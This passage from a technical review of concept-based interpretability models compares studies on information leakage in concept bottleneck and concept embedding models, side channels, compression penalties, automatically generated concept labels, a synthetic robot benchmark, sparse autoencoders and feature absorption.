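| | Concepts kept | Accuracy, full list (%) | Accuracy, shortened list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 2 of 3 | 100 | 78.6 |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 100 | 74.9 |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 100 | 65.5 |
| CUB | 22 of 112 | 100 | 83.6 |
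| HAM10K | 10 of 18 | 99.9 | 84.0 |

These figures assume perfect concept predictions, which real encoders do not achieve. On CUB, the complete list identifies every species, yet the joint model of Koh and colleagues still made fewer label errors than their independent one. Information from the rest of the image can therefore compensate both for missing concepts and for mistakes in the predicted ones.

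### The case against filling the gap

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts include the tumour's grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on the rest of the body, which the concepts do not cover. The model may then learn to store signs of the spread in its concept scores. A doctor who reads the grade cannot see what the recommendation is based on, and correcting the grade may also change the hidden information about the spread.

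Soft CBMs leaked more with the shortened concept lists in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the concept loss had a low weight, the models kept nearly all their label accuracy despite the missing concepts, but at high weights, label accuracy fell.

CEMs can carry much more extra information because the concept loss applies only to the score, not the vectors. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, CEMs were more accurate when their vectors carried more information about the label, whereas concept accuracy did not predict label accuracy. They also cite an earlier result on CUB, where CEMs kept essentially the same accuracy after losing up to 90 per cent of their labelled concepts.

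The CEM vectors also carried information about other concepts. Weighting the concept loss more heavily reduces leakage in a CBM, but in CEMs it made the scores cleaner and the vectors more informative about the other concepts. More frequent random interventions during training had the same effect. Parisini and colleagues count this as interconcept leakage, but their measure for CEMs includes information that the concepts' true labels share, so better concept learning alone can raise it. Correlation between concepts probably doesn't explain all of it, because the vectors clustered by the values of other concepts most clearly on a version of TabularToy whose concepts are only weakly correlated.

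They also identified an effect called alignment leakage. The aligned vector is the one that a correct intervention selects, which is the "present" vector for a black-headed bird and the "absent" vector for other birds. A CEM can learn to put more information about the species into whichever vector is aligned. Random interventions in training encourage this, because they send the label loss only through the aligned vector.

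Parisini and colleagues measure alignment leakage by subtracting the label information in the unaligned vectors from that in the aligned ones. They found a clear difference on TabularToy and CUB, but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K. Where there is leakage, correcting a concept can improve the prediction because it selects the vector that better identifies the label, even if the label predictor makes little use of the concept itself. They suggest that effects like this may help explain why CEMs respond well to interventions.

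Their advice to designers follows from these results:

1. Train several label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If even complex predictors do poorly, the list is probably incomplete.
2. If no further concept labels are available, conclude that the dataset does not suit a concept-based model for this task.
3. Choose a label predictor that is flexible enough. A linear predictor on a non-linear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.
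4. Avoid representations that are much richer than the labels. For a yes-or-no concept, this means avoiding logits and vectors.
5. Use the leakage scores to choose the weight of the concept loss. Very high weights can make training fail. On TabularToy, only three of five models reached 90 per cent label accuracy at each weight of 10 or more.

They also mention adding channels without concept labels to handle incomplete concept lists, but warn that a model may rely on such a channel so heavily that it bypasses its concepts.

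### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the same gap but reaches the opposite conclusion. Labelling every relevant concept is expensive, and designers cannot always know which concepts a task will need. Models that use automatically generated concept lists still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. If incomplete lists are normal, a rule against leakage would exclude concept-based models from most real tasks.

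The proposal is to allow leakage in a controlled form. Suppose each representation $\hat C_i$ has two parts: a concept part $\bar C_i$, which an intervention changes, and a residual $R_i$, which it leaves alone. With $R$ for all the residuals together and the subscript $-i$ for all concepts except $i$, the leakage is benign under two conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\textbf{Sufficiency:}\quad & I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C),\\
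\textbf{Localisation:}\quad & I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Sufficiency means the residuals supply all the information about the label that the concepts leave out, so they should carry as much as possible of what *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection* counts as leakage. Localisation means the concept part contributes as much to the label prediction as the true concept would.

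In the reptile example, an extra neuron that detects scales supplies the missing 0.8 bits, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second because the true tail label carries 0.17 bits about whether an animal is a reptile, but adds nothing once the scales are known. The neuron fails even though it records exactly the missing concept, because scales and tails are correlated in this collection. Correlated concepts make this condition hard to meet, as they do for independence.

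*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) adapts both conditions to hybrid CBMs, where all concepts share one block of extra neurons. It also defines a discrepancy for each condition to describe how far a model is from meeting it.

To achieve sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the label error after setting every concept to its true value:

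$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

With all concepts corrected, the label predictor receives the true concepts $C$ and the residual $R$. If the predictor is flexible enough, the lowest error it can reach is

$$H(Y\mid C,R) = H(Y\mid C) - I(Y;R\mid C).$$

Training cannot change the first term on the right, so it can reduce the error only by increasing the second term, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that an intervention already separates the concept from the residual, so it does not establish localisation.

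To localise concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. During training, the true value of "black head" often appears in one fixed place, and reading it there is simpler than having the encoder store a second copy elsewhere. In one experiment, a network with no separate concept loss received true concept values at 22 chosen neurons through $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{int}}$. It learned to respond to interventions, and its own activations at those neurons predicted the matching concepts with an average AUC of 80.8 per cent. This supports the hypothesis, though the network localised concepts much less well than models with a concept loss.

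The main comparison, on CUB with 22 concepts, is between an independently trained CBM, which has no leakage, and a leaky hybrid CBM with 500 extra neurons, trained with $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{int}}$. Both have linear label predictors, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The last row gives the average number of these inputs that each model shares with an independent CBM. For the independent CBM itself, the comparison is with a second training run.

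| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy (%) | 47.6 | 73.3 |
| Average concept AUC (%) | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Shared inputs among the top five | 4.45 | 4.31 |

Without $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{int}}$, the hybrid model shared only 2.01 of its top five inputs with the independent CBM. On the shortened CUB list, logit CBMs, large hybrids and CEMs without random interventions gained little or nothing from corrections, and some got worse. After training with $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{int}}$, they all improved as people corrected more concepts. Adding the loss made CEM training only about 10 per cent longer.

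The pattern held on four more tasks, including AwA2 with nine concepts and SUN, a dataset of 717 kinds of scene with about 20 images each. On SUN, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly dropped 75 per cent of the residual neurons during training to keep the models from memorising images. The loss did not help every design. On AwA2, ordinary joint CBMs became more accurate than independent ones before any corrections, but lost accuracy as people corrected concepts. Joint CBMs hold their extra information in the concept scores, so each correction erases some of it.

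### Testing the argument

Much of the 26-point gain may have a cause other than the incomplete concept list. Parisini and colleagues predicted labels with 83.6 per cent accuracy from true concept values on a 22-concept version of CUB. If the two lists match, missing concepts account for about 16 points of the independent CBM's errors, and another 36 come from wrong concept predictions or from its simpler label predictor. With a more accurate concept encoder, the independent CBM might then beat the hybrid model without any leakage.

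The intervention results are better evidence that the hybrid model fills the gap. After several corrections, the hybrid model was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected, so it must have used information that a linear predictor could not get from those concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a model without leakage can explain its predictions only partially if the concept list is incomplete. It is true that the concepts then do not fully determine the label, but they do fully determine the model's output. A person who knows the concept values that enter a hard CBM can work out exactly what it will predict. The hybrid is more accurate, but its predictions also depend on 500 unnamed numbers, so the concepts explain them only partially.

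The overlap in weights is weak evidence that the models use concepts in the same way, let alone that the concepts keep a constant meaning. The weights are the same for every image, so we cannot tell from them whether "black head" has a different score for different species. The ranking also depends on scale, because a neuron with large activations can strongly influence the output through a small weight. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but the activations of the extra neurons are not limited to that range. Even if each weight is small, 500 extra neurons can together influence the output more than five neurons with large weights.

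The paper excludes shortcuts and changes in the data on the grounds that they affect all neural networks. But $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{int}}$ directly rewards some shortcuts. In the training images of TravelingBirds, the background helps predict the species. If the concept list is incomplete, the background can therefore contribute to $I(Y;X\mid C)$, and a sufficient residual has to include this information. When the backgrounds change, the information becomes misleading, and correcting every concept does not remove it. MixCEM is designed to limit this damage by weakening its residuals when concept predictions are uncertain.

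None of this shows that concept embeddings themselves must vary with the image. The hybrid model represents each concept as a single number and keeps most of the extra information in a separate channel. Its accuracy suggests only that a model needs some input-dependent information when concepts are missing.

### A separate channel for missing information

Side channels began as a remedy for leakage. Makonnen and colleagues trace them to the loss of accuracy when models use hard concepts and independent training. A side channel restores some of that accuracy while keeping the concepts hard. It can be, for example, a vector or a mask predicted from the image, according to *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025). *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that side channels improve performance but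 make models less interpretable and interventions less effective.

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tested whether separating the channel from the concepts prevents this. Their label predictor receives the true concepts during training, along with a residual vector computed from the image. The label loss can change the residual but not the concept predictions, so any leakage has to go through the residual. They compared a plain residual with three ways of separating it from the concepts:

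- **Correlation penalty.** A loss term penalises correlation between concepts and residual.
- **Whitening.** A normalisation layer removes correlations among all the concept and residual values.
- **Mutual information penalty.** A second network learns to predict the residual from the concepts. The encoder then learns to make real pairs of concepts and residuals no more predictable than randomly matched ones.

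CIFAR-100 shows the accuracy limit clearly. Its 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five, and the groups are the only concepts. A model given only the correct group therefore has a one-in-five chance of naming the class. The table gives label accuracy with the model's own concepts, with true concepts, with concepts from another random image, and with a random residual.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | Own concepts | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
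|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| Plain residual | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| Correlation penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
| Whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| Mutual information penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

With true concepts, the model without a residual reached exactly the 20 per cent limit. Adding the plain residual tripled that figure, but the model's predictions hardly depended on its concepts, since replacing them with another image's concepts lowered accuracy by only one point. Replacing them with the true concepts raised accuracy to 72 per cent. Correct interventions can therefore improve a model's accuracy even when most wrong ones have little effect. The weight comparison on CUB cannot replace this test of interventions.

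The mutual information penalty made the model depend on both its concepts and its residual without lowering its accuracy. With a random residual, it scored 11 per cent, the same as the model with no residual. The other two methods remove only linear relationships, which explains why they barely changed the model's reliance on its concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues also found that estimated mutual information predicted accuracy with true concepts much better than correlation did. For residuals with 8 to 32 entries on CIFAR-100, mutual information explained 79 to 88 per cent of the variation in that accuracy, while correlation explained at most 13 per cent.

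A residual that is independent of the group can still identify the class when combined with the group, if it records only the class's position within the group, such as "third of five". Like the code "back matches head" in the flock, the residual then has no fixed meaning, because the same position refers to different classes in different groups. This may explain why accuracy fell to 8 per cent when the model received another image's group.

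On other datasets, the mutual information penalty reduced accuracy. On CUB with the complete list, a plain residual raised accuracy from 75 to 79 per cent, but the model still scored 75 per cent when given another bird's concepts. The penalty lowered the score with another bird's concepts to 19 per cent, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 79 to 76 per cent. On the knee x-rays, the penalty lowered accuracy from 72 to 67 per cent, below the 69 per cent of the model without a residual.

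The results were worse when Zabounidis and colleagues used CUB's noisy annotations for individual photographs. Accuracy was 47 per cent without a residual, 76 per cent with a plain residual and 73 per cent with a penalised one. Even the penalised model scored 54 per cent when given another bird's concepts. They conclude that in this case separation only hurts, because it forces the model to use unreliable concepts.

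A side channel also does not ensure that the concept predictions depend on the right part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested this on synthetic data, using models with residual connections from the input to the label. The concept predictions still depended heavily on parts of the input unrelated to the concept. For the deeper networks, the measure of this dependence stayed close to 1.

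### Compressing the concept layer

Designers can also keep all the information in the concept layer and limit how much of it there is. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add such a limit to existing concept-based models. With $Z$ for the encoder's internal features and $\hat C$ for the learned concepts, they maximise

$$I(Z;\hat C) + I(\hat C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;\hat C).$$

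The first two terms favour concepts that reflect the features and help predict the label. The last term penalises the information that the concepts carry about the image. This objective is estimated in two ways, one based on a bound and the other on a direct estimate of $I(X;\hat C)$.

The penalty $I(X;\hat C)$ includes information about the concept itself, whereas the minimal CBM penalises only the information left over once the concept's value is known. The second term rewards any information about the label, including leaked information. If a "tail" score also distinguishes lizards from salamanders, it tells us more about the label, and the objective can favour it as long as $\beta$ is small. The method therefore works best against details that help with neither the concepts nor the label.

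The table compares models on CUB with and without the direct version of the penalty. IntCEM is a CEM trained to make better use of interventions. The last column gives the oracle impurity score (OIS) after Galliamov and colleagues removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the label.

| Without → with penalty | Label accuracy (%) | OIS, all concepts | OIS, half the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
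| Hard CBM, independent | 64.4 → 69.1 | 3.8 → 3.7 | 14.3 → 14.0 |
| Soft CBM, joint | 70.8 → 72.6 | 4.7 → 2.0 | 16.3 → 13.2 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 71.8 → 73.4 | 4.3 → 2.6 | 16.0 → 13.1 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 → 77.3 | 8.7 → 6.1 | 20.9 → 18.0 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 76.1 → 77.4 | 3.9 → 2.7 | 14.2 → 11.1 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but all the models remained far below the 91.9 per cent that a network without concepts reached. The penalty made little difference on AwA2. On aPY, another dataset of objects with labelled attributes, it raised the joint soft CBM's accuracy from 79.7 to 86.0 per cent, close to the 86.6 per cent of the network without concepts. Interventions also worked better. The joint soft CBM's accuracy on CUB, averaged over different numbers of corrected groups, rose from 54.4 to 64.6 per cent.

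Removing concepts increased the OIS much more than the penalty reduced it. Galliamov and colleagues treat the increase as leakage, but the independent hard CBM had nearly the same increase, and its encoder is not trained on the label loss. Some of the increase must therefore come from the score itself or from the remaining concepts. The hard CBM also gained the most accuracy of any model in the table while its OIS barely changed, so lower leakage cannot explain that gain.

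It is also unclear whether compression causes the improvements. Galliamov and colleagues expected the penalty to reduce the information that concepts carry about the image. They saw this clearly in IntCEM, but ordinary CBMs sometimes compressed more without the penalty than with it. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that these CBMs discard useful information along with the noise. They also tried six values of $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty, but the effect on accuracy was inconclusive, and they used 0.5 throughout.

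## What measurements across models and concepts show

Most of the figures so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Researchers who compare other people's models have less reason to favour one design, and their results help show whether the conflicts appear in practice.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so some designers get the labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can be used to check whether a phrase such as "black wing" fits a photograph. Debole and colleagues compared three published models that use such labels with a CBM trained on human labels. Two of them, LaBo and the label-free CBM, use the network CLIP to score how well each phrase matches an image. The third, VLG-CBM, uses a network that also marks the concept's location in the image. They also tested a simple baseline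 trained on a chat model's yes-or-no answers about each image. All the models used the same concept list on each dataset.

To compute its leakage score, the team starts with the concepts least related to the label. One linear classifier predicts the label from the true values of these concepts, and another predicts it from the learned values. The team then adds the other concepts one at a time and averages how much better the learned values predict the label than the true values do. The maximum score is 1. F1 measures label accuracy by combining precision and recall. On CelebA, the models predict a person's gender from the other attributes.

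| | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | DCI | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: CBM, human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| CelebA: chat-model baseline | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CelebA: LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| CelebA: label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| CelebA: VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB: CBM, human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
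| CUB: chat-model baseline | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| CUB: LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CUB: label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CUB: VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Many of the concept AUCs are below 0.5. If they are areas under a ROC curve, this is worse than chance, and the models usually ranked images without a concept above images with it. But they may be areas under a precision-recall curve, where the chance level is the share of images that have the concept. On 3dshapes, each image has 5 of the 42 concepts, so the chance level would average about 0.12. The chat-model baseline scored 0.17.

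The abstract's conclusion that concept accuracy and quality are "not strongly correlated" is reasonable for leakage but not for disentanglement or purity. Across 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the DCI score, which measures disentanglement, and −0.76 with the OIS, where a lower score means greater purity. Debole and colleagues had described the same pattern in their 2025 preprint, but without the coefficients. Leakage was not correlated with either DCI or OIS.

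Even the 0.86 should be treated with some caution. The 75 models are five runs of each of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and repeated runs gave almost identical results, so there are closer to 15 independent observations. Low accuracy can also reduce the DCI score directly, because a learned concept that is mostly noise is not clearly more relevant to the concept it is meant to represent than to any other.

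These results show no conflict between concept accuracy and disentanglement. On all three datasets, the CBM trained on human labels had the highest concept AUC and DCI score and the lowest OIS, but it still leaked information.

There is some evidence that label accuracy conflicts with low leakage. Accuracy and leakage had a correlation of 0.64 overall and 0.97 on CUB, but they were uncorrelated on CelebA and 3dshapes. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that part of this correlation is built into the leakage score, because learned concepts that predict the label poorly cannot outperform the true ones. LaBo had almost no leakage on CUB, but its label F1 was only 0.27.

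Models with similar leakage scores can also leak in different ways. On CelebA, the CBM scored 0.41 and LaBo 0.42. LaBo leaked a little through every concept, while the CBM leaked mainly through a few, especially "big lips" and "bald". The CBM's leakage would probably be easier for a designer to find and fix.

### A benchmark with a known rule

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the model or from the concept labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoid this by drawing robots whose type follows a known rule. A robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent" depending on features such as its head, mouth and feet. The feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but the rule considers only whether they are pointy, not their exact shape.

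Models were trained with two concept lists. The first contains "pointy feet" and the other concepts in the rule, except for elbows, which matter little. The second imitates what annotators might write down after looking at the training images, so it replaces "pointy feet" with the six foot shapes that appear in those images. The other four foot shapes appear only in the test, on 40 per cent of the robots, and all six foot concepts are absent for these robots.

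The table shows results for the list of foot shapes. The probabilistic CBM represents concepts as random variables, and the energy-based CBM trains concept detection and label prediction together. The leakage scores come from a single training run, while the accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| | CTL | ICL | Label accuracy (%) | After correcting all concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
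| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0 | 84.3 |

Before corrections, the models with more leakage were more accurate, as expected when the concept list is incomplete. This is weak evidence because it covers only four models, and the leakage scores come from a single run.

The energy-based CBM's low leakage is misleading. Until someone intervenes, this model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so it can do so without encoding extra information about the label in its concept predictions. CTL and ICL measure leakage only in the concepts, so they don't detect information that passes directly from the image to the label.

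The CBM's CTL of 0.052, by contrast, may overstate the problem. When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced this model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to 0 or 1, its accuracy did not change at all. This suggests that its label predictor already receives rounded values. If so, the extra information in the concept scores never reaches the label prediction.

In the same test, the CEM's accuracy fell by 18.0 points on the robots the procedure selected, even though the corrections only confirmed what the model had already predicted. Setting the concepts to their true values raised accuracy by 9.3 points on the same robots. The CEM's label predictor therefore depends on more than whether each concept is present.

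The benchmark also provides rare direct evidence about consistency. For robots with new foot shapes, all six foot concepts are "absent", so consistent vectors would carry no information about the feet. The CEM's vectors did carry this information, since a linear classifier trained on these robots could tell pointy feet from flat ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy. A classifier trained on the familiar foot shapes was right for only 30 to 90 per cent of the new ones, depending on the training run. Where accuracy was 30 per cent, well below chance, the vectors often indicated the opposite of what they had indicated for familiar feet.

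The label predictor had the same problem. In one run, the difference between pointy and flat feet changed its logit for "Glorp" by 8.4 on average for familiar shapes, but by only 0.1 for new ones. Extra information in an embedding therefore helps make up for a missing concept only if it has the same form in new images as in training.

The probabilistic CBM shows that a fixed vector is not enough either. When a person corrects a concept, this model replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". The images were too small for the model to detect the robots' knees, and its two vectors for "has knees" were nearly identical. The representation after a correction was consistent, but it gave the label predictor almost no information.

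With the list of foot shapes, none of the models beat an ordinary network, which reached 88 per cent. With the list that included "pointy feet", the plain CBM rose from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent when all concepts were corrected, more than any other model in the comparison. The CEM reached 89.2 per cent. These results support completing the concept list where possible before adding capacity to the representations.

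Learning an incomplete list of concepts can itself reduce a model's accuracy. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained the energy-based CBM without its concept losses, it became about 8 points more accurate before any corrections. They conclude that learning the incomplete list had made the model's image encoding less informative about the label.

The team also tested label-free CBMs on real photographs, using 25 CUB species. Correcting every concept lowered the model's accuracy from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent, but raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on human labels from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent. This may be because CLIP's version of a concept differs from the human one, so the corrections don't match the concepts the model learned. But on the robots, label-free models lost a similar amount of accuracy when given their own concept scores in rounded form, so much of their accuracy must have come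 from small differences between scores that rounding removes.

Debole and colleagues measured a leakage score of only 0.01 for the label-free CBM on CUB. The two studies used different numbers of species and concepts, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Still, a leakage score near zero is not enough to show that people can safely correct a model's concepts.

### Raising the correlation between concepts

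Researchers also look for concepts inside networks trained without concept labels. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, did this with two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then made one pair of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more and more often in the training data, while keeping the language models fixed.

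The team compared linear probes, which learn from concept labels, with sparse autoencoders, which do not. A sparse autoencoder converts a network's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input, and learns to rebuild the activations from them. To score an autoencoder, they found the feature that correlated most strongly with each concept and averaged these correlations. For probes, they used the probe's output instead of a feature.

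The probes' average stayed steady until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.5 and then declined, but the probes still did better than the autoencoders up to a correlation of about 0.9. One kind of autoencoder, trained on the differences between paired sentences, stayed steady up to 1.0, as its theory predicts. The flock's correlation of 0.6 is just above the point where the probes' average began to decline.

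The autoencoders got high DCI disentanglement scores, which means most features were relevant to only one concept. However, each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept without changing others. They raised the best feature for a concept to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others. If raising the "past tense" feature shifts past tense by 2, positive sentiment by 1 and science by 1, its selectivity is 1.

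Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. The measure is strict because it sums the side effects over seven to nine values of the other concepts. Some concepts scored higher, up to 1.29. But the DCI scores did not indicate that the side effects would be so large.

Stronger correlation between concepts in the autoencoders' training data did not explain the side effects. When the correlation increased from 0.1 to 0.9, selectivity and a matching measure of how much other features affect a concept rose in six comparisons and fell in six. The experiment changed the correlation only in that data, so the language models may already have linked the concepts.

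Mueller and colleagues also raised two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the individual effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Features can therefore act without interfering with each other and still affect the same concepts. For example, if one feature shifts positive sentiment by 3 and another shifts it by 1, together they would shift it by 4. They warn that methods that aim for orthogonal features may not find features with separate effects.

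These tests used four concepts in simple generated sentences, with values far above the normal range. The side effects may be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

### Holding a whole concept in one place

A concept's representation could be pure simply because it leaves out much of the concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, check for this by measuring both properties. They choose a subspace for a concept, a set of directions within a network's activations, and ask four questions:

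- How well can a classifier predict the concept from inside the subspace?
- How well can it still predict the concept from the rest of the activations?
- How poorly can it predict another concept from inside the subspace?
- How much does removing the subspace damage the prediction of the other concept?

An ideal subspace contains all the information about its own concept and none about the other. The team uses "leakage" to mean information about a concept that is found outside that concept's subspace, not extra information inside the concept's representation.

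The first experiment looked at gender and profession in BERT, a language model, using short biographies. A subspace from an ordinary linear classifier and one from LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, each contained all the readily available information about gender. Removing the LEACE subspace left almost none of that information, but gender was still easy to predict after removing the classifier's subspace. A network can therefore store the same concept in several places, and a finding that two concepts lie in orthogonal subspaces may apply to only one of those places.

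The measures were also asymmetric. The gender subspaces contained little information about profession, but the profession subspaces contained some about gender. A single direction can hardly distinguish 28 professions, but a subspace large enough to do so has room for information about gender.

The trade-off was clearest in HuBERT, a speech model, where the concepts were the speaker and the speech sound. Subspaces based on 40 speakers did not fully capture the identities of 40 new speakers. Using 1,172 speakers with the same number of dimensions helped only a little. Increasing the number of dimensions, up to 700, captured steadily more information about new speakers, but also more about the speech sounds.

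This conflict differs from the one between independence and constant meaning, because Naowarat and colleagues changed the size of the subspace and did not penalise dependence between concepts. Size alone explains part of the result, since even a small random subspace revealed a good deal about the speech sounds. The experiment does show that tests on familiar cases can exaggerate success, as the results were close to ideal when the team tested the subspace on the same speakers they had used to estimate it.

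### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders can also make a concept's meaning inconsistent. Their training penalises active features, which favours merging concepts that occur together. Researchers use the term "feature absorption" for cases where a specific feature takes over part of a general one in this way.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a network represents every bird with a vector $b$ of length 1. If the bird is a crow, it adds a second vector $u$, also of length 1 and at right angles to $b$. An autoencoder could learn these features in two ways:

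| | "Bird" feature | "Crow" feature | Total activation for a crow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | along $b$ | along $u$ | $1 + 1 = 2$ |
| Absorption | along $b$ | along $b+u$ | $0 + \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ |

Both versions rebuild every image exactly, but absorption needs less activation, so training favours it. The "bird" feature is then active for sparrows and robins but not for crows, so someone who uses it to find birds will miss every crow. Among birds, its activation also depends on whether the bird is a crow, which violates consistency.

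Absorption depends on correlation between the concepts. Every crow is a bird, so the autoencoder never has to represent $u$ without $b$. If some crows were not birds, the merged feature alone could not reconstruct those crows.

A designer could discourage absorption by penalising features that are not at right angles, much as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* does for concept vectors. In the example, the merged "crow" feature is at 45 degrees to the "bird" feature, a cosine of 0.71, so the penalty would be large. If the penalty were weighted heavily enough, the separate features would have a lower total loss than the merged ones.

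But a penalty on the squared cosine would not remove absorption completely. If the "crow" feature tilts 10 degrees from $u$ towards $b$, the total activation for a crow falls from 2 to 1.84, while the squared cosine is only 0.03. For small tilts, the reduction in activation grows in proportion to the angle and the penalty in proportion to its square, so some tilt always lowers the total loss. With a 10-degree tilt, the "bird" feature's activation would be 0.82 for a crow and 1 for any other bird.

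In this example, requiring that few features be active makes the general concept inconsistent, while requiring that features be orthogonal makes it more consistent. As with concept vectors, this benefit depends on the network itself storing the two concepts in orthogonal directions.

### Another kind of consistency penalty

In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) add penalties that encourage both sparsity and consistency. Their method, GRACE, approximates the embedding of a picture or video with a weighted combination of vectors for phrases from a large vocabulary. The sparsity penalty favours using only a few phrases.

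The consistency penalty makes the weights similar for pictures or videos of the same category, such as those from the same location, and different for those of other categories. It is meant to make food concepts, for example, more common in kitchen videos than in sports videos. This is nearly the opposite of keeping a concept's meaning the same in every context. A knife should get the same weight for "knife" in a kitchen as in a workshop, but the penalty favors different weights.

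The weights also add up to 1. If a second object appears beside the knife and the model gives it some weight, less remains for everything else, even though the knife has not changed. Each weight therefore describes a concept's share of the picture, which depends on the context.

Peirone and colleagues report that GRACE improved agreement with human judgements by 10.6 per cent on the ConVisBench benchmark. This supports using GRACE to describe pictures, but it does not test whether a concept keeps the same representation when its surroundings change.

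### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary the strength of an independence penalty and measure independence, consistency and accuracy together. Funke and colleagues compared accuracy with and without a demand for independence. Tests of minimal CBMs varied a penalty on extra information and measured leakage and accuracy, but that penalty is meant to promote consistency, so those tests cannot show what happens as the demand for independence increases.

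The robot benchmark could support such an experiment, because its users can set how often each combination of body parts appears. A researcher could fix the correlation between two parts at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and train models at each level with an increasingly strong independence penalty. The three-premise proof predicts no conflict at zero correlation, and a loss of either consistency or information at higher correlations. The experiment would show which loss ordinary training produces and how large it is.
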